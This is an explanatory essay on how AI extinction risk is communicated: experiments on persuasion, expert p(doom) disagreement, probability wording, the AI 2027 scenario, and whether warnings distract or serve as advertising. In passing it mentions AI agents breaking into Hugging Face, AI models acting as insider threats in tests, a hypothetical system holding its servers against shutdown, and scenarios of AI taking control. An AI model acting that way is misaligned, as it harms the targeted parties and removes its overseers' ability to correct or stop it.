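Critics of AI coverage often complain about anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it were a person, because they think it leads readers to overestimate what AI can do and to fear it for the wrong reasons. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans. They took published explanations of language models and of recommendation systems (the software that suggests films or products) and edited each into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the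 mechanisms behind them". Participants read seven or eight pages and had to pass a comprehension test.

The verbs made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured thirteen outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control and whether AI would replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for both technologies, the results for twelve outcomes fit the hypothesis that the language had no effect better than the alternative, and the thirteenth was inconclusive. The researchers note that small effects could still build up over years of reading, which a single session wouldn't reveal.

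To check that their survey could detect a change in views, Hou and colleagues gave another group a "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on how its models behaved in tests as possible "insider threats". The 97 people who read it became more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. They also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, and even a small change can produce a large one if it is consistent enough.

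The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the question closest to existential risk. This may be because the survey used different statements before and after the reading. The first set was fairly mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. The second was more extreme and included a statement that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. A reader could become much more worried and still agree less with the second set than the first. The safety-testing questions also changed, so part of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the new questions. The result on AI's overall effect on society is more trustworthy because that question stayed the same. The researchers could have allowed for the different questions by comparing the Doomsday readers with the other four groups, who answered them too, but they tested the packet using only the Doomsday readers' own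 answers before and after.

### How large are the changes?

The studies used different scales, but their average changes can be roughly compared as percentages of each scale's full range.

| Study | What people saw | Change measured against | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main poll | One short argument | Their own earlier answer | 1.3% |
| Kestin and Soares | A public event of about an hour | Their own earlier answer | 6.4% |
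| Existential Risk Observatory | A news article or video | Their own earlier answer | 6.8% |
| *Science Communication* experiment | An article on everyday risks | A control group | 13% for AI's effects, 3.5% for regulation |

The largest figure comes from the study with the strongest design, so the other results aren't obviously the product of poor methods. But the top three rows are about the probability of extinction or disempowerment, and the last is about whether AI will be good or bad for things like jobs and schools. It is easier to feel a bit worse about AI in general than to revise a number for the end of humanity. (How people understand such numbers is a research subject of its own.)

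General attitudes also seem to change more easily than opinions about what anyone should do. The article on everyday risks changed people's views of AI's effects almost four times as much as their views on regulation. The Doomsday packet clearly changed what people thought of AI's effect on society, but it seems to have had little or no effect on how much they blamed users or developers when something went wrong. In Roniger's experiment, the frightening and hopeful articles both made people only slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks in the next six months.

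### What happens after the survey

None of these studies reports following up with participants weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory wrote that earlier research suggests about half of such an effect persists, but it didn't measure how much of its own effect lasted. The best evidence on how these effects fade comes from experiments on other political subjects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot set up to persuade them, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

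After a longer gap, much less of the effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with either a chatbot or a human persuader, and contacted them again five to ten months later. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers, who could win cash prizes. Among the 2,782 people who replied, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

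If the effect on the Harvard audience faded at the same rate, about 2.5 of its 6.4 points would be left after a month and less than one by the following winter. That may be too pessimistic, because someone who leaves a talk worried can buy the book, and after the summer of 2026 they would have kept seeing the subject in the news. This repetition could make the change in belief last longer than one produced by a single conversation about, say, tax policy. It could also mean that most of the persuasion comes from the news and the talk hardly matters.

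Most of these studies also presented only one side, whereas in ordinary life people who hear a warning also hear from someone who thinks it is nonsense. The Harvard event included counterarguments, but the book's author was there to answer them. Only AI Impacts' early poll added written objections without replies, and there the direction of the change reversed. One commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether people were reacting to the substance or merely to the fact that somebody disagreed.

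Support for regulation may withstand counterarguments better than p(doom) does. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland, 2025) found that many Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic regulation proposals it tested. An argument that extinction is unlikely needn't weaken that support.

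The studies of AI risk recorded at most what people intended to do, which is a poor guide to what they will do, as the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues showed. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used a better method. They gave people a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children and let them donate any part of it. People gave about 21p more after talking to the chatbot than after an unrelated chat, and about 7p more after talking to a professional canvasser. When the researchers gave people a new chance to donate four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect. The paper also cites earlier work in which the conversations that changed people's attitudes weren't the ones that made them act.

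### What would settle it?

A decisive experiment would randomly assign members of the public, including people who would never attend a talk on AI risk, to one of four groups. The first would read an unrelated text about AI, such as the one on music, the second the argument alone, the third the argument and the best objection to it, and the fourth the argument, the objection and a reply. The researchers would need several texts for each argument, so that one badly written example couldn't decide the result, and people who disagree about AI risk should approve the texts beforehand. Every participant should answer the same questions in the same format. Half should answer only after reading, because people who have just stated a number may want to stick to it.

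The researchers would contact everyone again after a month and after a year, and compare those who replied with those who didn't. They would also offer people a real choice, such as whether to keep a small bonus or give it to a group campaigning for or against slowing AI down. It would also be useful to test what people had understood, so that an argument wouldn't be judged the best because it misled them. Other experiments have looked at whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, and a few questions on that would be easy to add.

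Most existing studies are too small for this. As a rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is

*16 × (standard deviation ÷ size of the effect)²*

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of statistical significance. Suppose that people's p(doom) answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a guess that seems reasonable for answers averaging 24%. An effect the size of Harvard's 6.4 points would then need about 240 people in each group, and about 1,500 if only 40% of it was left after a month. AI Impacts' 1.3 points would need about 5,900 in each group straight after reading, and some 37,000 a month later. Asking people for their views beforehand would reduce these numbers, but only for the half of the sample that answered twice.

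Four groups of 5,900 people would be enough to detect even the small immediate effect, and could still detect an audience effect as large as Harvard's after most of it had faded. Hou and colleagues paid each person $16.50 for a task of about 40 minutes. At that rate, the first round would cost a little under $400,000. The Future of Life Institute spent about twenty times as much on its advertising campaign in February 2026.

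## How can an uncertain and unprecedented risk be stated accurately?

A persuasive argument can still mislead people, so communicators also need to know what an accurate statement of the risk would look like. For ordinary dangers, it would be a frequency. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened, so estimates rest on judgement, and specialists' judgements differ widely. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts p(doom) at effectively zero. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts it at 99%.

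### What an average of expert opinion hides

Averaging the experts' numbers to deal with the spread can give a figure that none of them would accept. For example, the average of LeCun's and Yampolskiy's is about 50%, which both would call badly wrong.

An average can hide disagreement among experts, as the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* shows. Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking for a p(doom). One statement was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that beats the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, "is too far away to be worth worrying about". The average answer was 2.98 on a five-point scale, almost exactly neutral, but 42% of the experts agreed and enough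 disagreed to offset them. The safety researchers averaged 1.86 and the academics 3.18.

Field found that experts tended to see AI either as a controllable tool, with no goals of its own, that people can always switch off, or as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Anyone who sees AI as a tool rejects the third step of the argument for catastrophe, that some systems will seek power, so their p(doom) should be near zero whatever they think of the other steps.

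Suppose that 60 of 100 experts think of AI as a tool and put the risk at 1%, while the other 40 think of it as an agent and put the risk at 30%. The average is 12.6%, a figure none of them gave, and the median is 1%. If the survey had reached 40 from the first group and 60 from the second, the average would be 18.4% and the median 30%. The headline figure would then depend mostly on which experts responded. A reporter with room for one sentence would tell readers more by writing that experts disagree about whether AI will have goals of its own.

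Some experts take catastrophic risks seriously and also think they are overstated. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field suspects some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the link between knowledge and worry was weak. Knowing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because someone who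 finds the worry silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Communicators therefore shouldn't tell the public that the sceptics are simply uninformed.

### A harm too large to weigh

Even if everyone agreed on a probability, people would still have to weigh it against the size of the harm, which they do badly when the harm is very large. Psychologists call it *scope insensitivity* when concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

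Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Choosing the second means treating extinction as uniquely bad, because only extinction rules out a recovery. Other groups answered altered versions of the question.

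| Version of the question | British people who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Humans die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humans die, and survival would have led to a far better world | 77% | 67% |

The low figures in the first row are consistent with correct arithmetic. With eight billion people alive, the step from no deaths to 80% dead adds 6.4 billion deaths, and the step from 80% to everyone adds 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only deaths should find the first step worse. People disagree about whether the lost future counts as well, which is a moral question. A campaigner who says extinction is uniquely bad should therefore explain that this depends on valuing people who don't exist yet.

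Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested people's sense of scale more directly in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). The median American in their first survey put the chance of extinction within a century, from any cause, at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%. In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be to deserve top priority. This reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which is still enormous in terms of expected deaths. If a 40% chance of losing the city deserved top priority, a 0.005% chance of losing all eight billion people would carry the same expected number of deaths.

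Lowering the threshold also had no detectable effect on people's priorities. The people who had considered the city gave extinction no higher priority relative to healthcare, education and other issues than the others did. A lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying the chance of a harm by its size didn't change the priority people gave extinction either, but they put its probability lower, at a median of 5% compared with 12% among people who had no lesson.

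Some of this may be reasonable, since people may doubt that more spending would reduce the risk, or feel they owe more to those suffering now. But it suggests that a more exact p(doom) would do little to make voters care more about the issue.

### A number needs a period

When Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade, he gave the period, which people often drop when they repeat such figures. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly figure is

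*1 − (1 − total risk)^(1 ÷ number of years)*

A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05%. Writers can use the same formula to compare estimates that cover different periods.

| Estimate | Outcome | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% in ten years | Extinction from AI | Over 1.05% |
| Hinton: 10–20% in thirty years | Extinction from AI | 0.35–0.74% |
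| Christiano: 15% in three years | Catastrophic loss of control | 5.3% |
| Median American in Coleman and colleagues' first survey: 5% in a hundred years | Extinction from any cause | 0.05% |

The yearly risk in Christiano's estimate is between seven and fifteen times as high as in Hinton's, though the two estimates look alike in a headline. Some of the gap must come from the difference in outcome, since people could lose control of AI and survive.

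A constant annual risk is only a convenience for comparison. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to depend on how capable the systems are, so they might put the risk at 0.1% a year for five years and 2% a year for the next five, which also comes to about 10%. Extending the constant rate much beyond ten years would also be misleading. At 1.05% a year, the risk over a century is 65%, which Hubinger's estimate doesn't imply. It is safest to repeat the period the speaker gave.

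### Words, ranges and trust

Many writers prefer to call a catastrophe "unlikely" or "a real possibility" rather than give a number. Climate scientists have tried to make such words exact. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study in which Budescu and his colleagues showed people eight sentences from the reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. They collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

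Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped people understand what the IPCC meant. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the study for the news site SciDev.Net, write that the share who understood rose from 27% to 40%, so most people still misread the sentences even with the numbers in them. Budescu told them that people may have let their own opinion of the event affect their answers. He also blames the IPCC's definitions, which are more extreme than ordinary usage.

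Professionals disagree about these words too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Official definitions also conflict. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% in the American intelligence guidelines tested in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), but at most 10% for the IPCC. An intelligence analyst using those guidelines could therefore call a p(doom) of 15% "very unlikely", while a climate scientist using the IPCC's definition could not.

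These findings should apply well to AI, because they are about how people understand words and don't depend on how anyone arrived at the probability. MIRI's advertising campaign, for example, said AI would "very likely" kill everyone. The IPCC defines that phrase as a probability of at least 90%, but many readers will have understood a lower one. A company that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" may leave readers more worried than it intended.

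Communicators also fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), running four experiments with 4,249 people and another with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some people read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. On the BBC site, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in either.

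P(doom) is about the future, unlike an unemployment figure. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested something closer to it, a forecast of daily COVID-19 deaths in the coming week. They gave British people a figure of 591, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Again the range did no detectable harm, but a vague caveat made the number seem less trustworthy. Findings in the wider literature are more mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people but dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

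It is much less clear that the findings on trust apply to AI catastrophe. Epidemiologists fitted their models to recorded deaths, and anyone could check the forecast a week later. A range for p(doom) describes either one person's doubts about their own guess or the spread between several people's guesses. Kerr and colleagues studied only uncertainty about a number, which they distinguish from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. The quality of the evidence is the bigger problem for p(doom), and writing "5–20%" could make a guess look like a measurement.

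People may also pay little attention to how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range around an unemployment figure, people didn't see the figure as more or less uncertain. If that holds for AI, "8–12%" and "1–60%" could strike readers as about equally vague. A statement like "my guess is 10%, but it rests on arguments, not data, and a good argument could move it to 2% or 40%" would be clearer.

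### Stories that sound likelier than they are

Some communicators tell a story instead of giving a bare number, but the probabilities of the story's steps multiply just as those of Carlsmith's premises do. Suppose a story has five steps: AI takes over programming, this speeds up AI research, the resulting system is misaligned, its makers don't notice, and it takes control. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 33%, chance of coming true. The story seems more likely than that because each added detail makes it easier to imagine. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it.

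The calculation gives the chance of this particular story, but AI could also take control in other ways. If it had a 20% chance of doing so if this story did not come true, the total chance of AI taking control would be about 46%. Readers can therefore also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a catastrophe is improbable because one detailed account of it is.

### "AI 2027"

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It begins with unreliable AI agents in mid-2025. AI then takes over programming, and during 2027 it improves itself into superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, companies race ahead and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and people keep control.

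Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, previously worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he published the forecast "What 2026 Looks Like", which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years that followed. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the think-tank RAND, Thomas Larsen, a former researcher at MIRI, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material, and *AI 2027* says that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

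Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that the events were the team's best guess at what would happen, and that Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more entertaining. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the rewriting made the story more vivid without making it more probable, and readers can easily mistake vividness for probability.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the interviewer asked whether readers should take the story as plausible, as the most likely outcome or as the median. Lifland answered that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. When the story was published, the team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 48% later or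 never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 72% chance that 2027 will end without superintelligence. Someone who sees only the title will probably take 2027 as a deadline.

*AI 2027* drew a lot of attention within two weeks, as Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) noted in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*. 80,000 Hours' video about it later got millions of views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* refers to an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to danger, so the report's title had become shorthand for a position.

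Critics called *AI 2027* science fiction. Kokotajlo replied that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he had tried to predict what would happen. In *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a defender points out that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety, and the critic answers that this doesn't show he gave up the company's assumptions. The defender also cites a footnote in *AI 2027* which says that the scenario doesn't mix prediction with recommendation and that its writers hope it won't come true.

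In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the final surge takes up 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, which matches the project's new dates of late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the surge further, before allowing for any help from AI itself. In a reply to a reader, it also conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. A later study by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had suggested that AI slowed them down.

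*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* grades its authors' own forecast, which creates an obvious temptation to be generous, but it uses the harsher of two methods. It reports that averaging the individual predictions, instead of the categories they belonged to, would have given a pace of 75%, or 84% by the median. But the grade covers only the easiest part of the forecast. Measures of AI's capabilities in 2025 provide very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers.

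The AI Futures Project also kept revising its forecasts. It published a new model in December 2025, a post in January 2026 to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed, and an update in April with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasts that respond to evidence ought to move both ways, because a forecaster who could tell that the next revision would be towards a later date should have chosen a later date already. Critics can still present every revision as a retreat.

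### Three ways to state the same fear

A speaker who is worried about extinction could put it in any of these ways:

- "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die."
- "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2036, mainly because nobody can reliably check what goals a system has."
- "I would halve my estimate if researchers learned to check a system's goals, and double it if a system held on to its own servers for a month while its owners tried to shut it down."

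The flat claim fits on a book cover, and readers don't have to interpret a percentage. It is also the most accurate of the three for someone who is nearly certain. Yampolskiy would understate his view if he wrote that AI "may" be dangerous, and MIRI's bluntness is honest for the same reason. But people with a p(doom) of 10% would misrepresent their view if they adopted MIRI's sentence because it sounds stronger. Readers who later learn that most experts disagree may also feel tricked.

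An unhedged prediction with a date can be publicly proved wrong. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* warns that people are more suspicious of an organisation that has been wrong before. The title of MIRI's book avoids this problem by giving a condition and no date, so the passage of time alone can't refute it. But readers also can't test it until somebody builds a superintelligence.

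Probabilities suit an uncertain speaker better, and giving the reasons behind them lets readers disagree with a particular step in the argument. The research on ranges suggests that giving a number needn't reduce trust much. But journalists tend to quote the number and drop the reasons, which leaves the public with the kind of bare figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy.

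A single probability is also very hard to prove wrong. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2036 at 99%, 10% and 1%, and no catastrophe happens. That outcome was 90 times as likely under the 10% forecast as under the 99% one, so it is strong evidence against the 99% forecast. But it was only 1.1 times as likely under the 1% forecast as under the 10% one, so it barely helps anyone choose between those two. People who state a p(doom) can make their views easier to test by adding smaller predictions that come due sooner, as *AI 2027* did.

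Writers who say what would change their minds give readers something to watch for in the meantime. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), for example, grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it states beforehand what evidence would reverse each verdict. Sceptics can do the same without accepting any numerical estimate. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool could say what a system would have to do before they called it an agent.

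This form also has problems. A list of conditions is too long for a headline, and people who want exact information may take it for evasion. Speakers can reinterpret a condition once events have met it. Some of the evidence that would settle the question might come too late to act on. None of the experiments on trust tested whether speakers gain credibility by saying what would change their minds, though a future experiment could easily do so.

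A statement of what would change someone's mind is most useful when they write it down before an event that both sides will want to cite as support. If the commentators who disagreed about the attack on Hugging Face had said in June what a break-in by AI agents would show, readers could have checked whether any of them had changed their mind.

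## Can public warnings do harm?

Even an accurately worded warning can have bad effects. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, works as advertising for AI companies, and has drawn people into building the technology. Since an attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, people have also argued about whether such talk encourages violence.

### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

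In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper responding to the editorial, quotes a Washington Post article from the following week, in which critics accused people worried about extinction of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract individual readers from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants in each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group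 saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group. The last column is the probability of getting a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 0.05.

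| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | under 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale | 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.31 on a 1–10 scale | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale | under 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale | 0.22 |
| | Third | +0.14 on a 1–10 scale | 0.56 |
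| How likely present harms are | Second | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale | 0.71 |
| How much present harms would matter | Second | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the adjustment, about three would look significant by chance even if none were true.

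Only one result in the table suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, though the result just missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, didn't find this effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that its result would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. The second experiment did differ from the third, in that half its participants were British and each person rated only one statement of each kind. But in the other six comparisons about present harms, concern either rose or didn't change. People in every group also still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

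This is good evidence that a reader who learns about one danger from AI doesn't stop caring about the others. It can't show the effect of years of such headlines, because participants saw five of them once and answered straight away. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas legislators have limited committee time and foundations have limited grant money. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the cautious claim that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

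There is much less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that talk of existential risk had distracted politicians from current problems, and found few. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which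 found that AI ethics organisations were still getting funding and that public interest in their subjects had held steady or grown.

These examples show that legislators and donors kept addressing present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction, so he has an interest in the answer. The paper does concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

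Existential risk appeared in only about 2.8% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, so most of the time the warnings crowded out little other news coverage. They could still have displaced other stories during the busiest weeks of 2023.

Narayanan had accused the pause letter of hiding real harms behind speculative ones. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he said he had been wrong that speculative risks would distract people from real harms, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought this distraction hadn't happened in policy either, because people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about present harms had often helped each other without meaning to.

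### Are AI companies advertising?

A company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Michael Serazio, who studies communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the danger can be real and the warning can still help sell the technology, whether or not the speaker intends it to. He reasons that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle some work emails. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping for share offerings worth a trillion dollars.

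That isn't a sound inference, since a technology can kill many people, as nerve gas can, without being useful for tasks like writing emails. But investors might still make it. Serazio is right that sincerity doesn't settle the matter, because a true belief can also be good for business. When Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", for example, he was describing his motives, not how the warning affects a share price.

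Serazio's own research gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies have paid for advertisements in which AI organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. So companies spend their advertising budgets mostly on selling convenience.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, accuses AI companies of trying to avoid regulation. He argues that they draw attention to future dangers so that the present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control what they have built. He compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence against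 smoking by asking for more research.

Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

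The order of events fits his explanation, but it also fits others. Von der Leyen may have believed the scientists who signed the statement, and politicians often weaken laws because they worry about economic growth. Kayser-Bril doesn't identify a meeting like the one at the Plaza Hotel, and he thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the message worked. He also points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 stopped developing AI. An executive could sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone, although doing so looks like hypocrisy.

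Some of the companies' caution cost them money in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the release of a new model after internal safety tests. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If a company warned about its product only to help sell it, it would have no obvious reason to hold the product back.

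But these delays are only modest evidence of sincerity. Two weeks is about 4% of a year. OpenAI's agents had also just broken into another company's computers, so OpenAI's lawyers might have wanted a pause even if nobody there believed AI could cause extinction. A pause before anything had gone wrong would have been more convincing. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, though a reputation for caution helps a company that wants to sell shares.

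The industry's lobbying doesn't fit a single explanation either. According to Transformer, Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. It campaigns for the industry, so some executives are paying to resist restrictions while others warn that AI is dangerous. OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed, but Reuters reports that it called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026.

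A critic could treat a company's support for a law or its opposition as evidence that its warnings are advertising, by saying either that it wants rules smaller competitors can't afford or that the warnings were a distraction from regulation. Lobbying is useful evidence only if the critic says in advance what an honest company would do. One reasonable test is whether a company supports a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, such as a limit that applies only to the most powerful models. By that standard, OpenAI's opposition to the California bill counts against it.

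Swoboda and colleagues also defend the companies by pointing to a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers told the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. They argue that a company that wanted people to hear how dangerous its technology was would not need to silence its staff. However, it might want to choose which dangers people heard about, since a distant superintelligence is less embarrassing than a fault in a product already on sale. Frightening politicians is also a risky way to avoid regulation, because it might lead them to regulate.

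### Have warnings sped up AI?

By February 2023 Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that AGI would probably kill everyone. That month Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate its development. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel peace prize for this.

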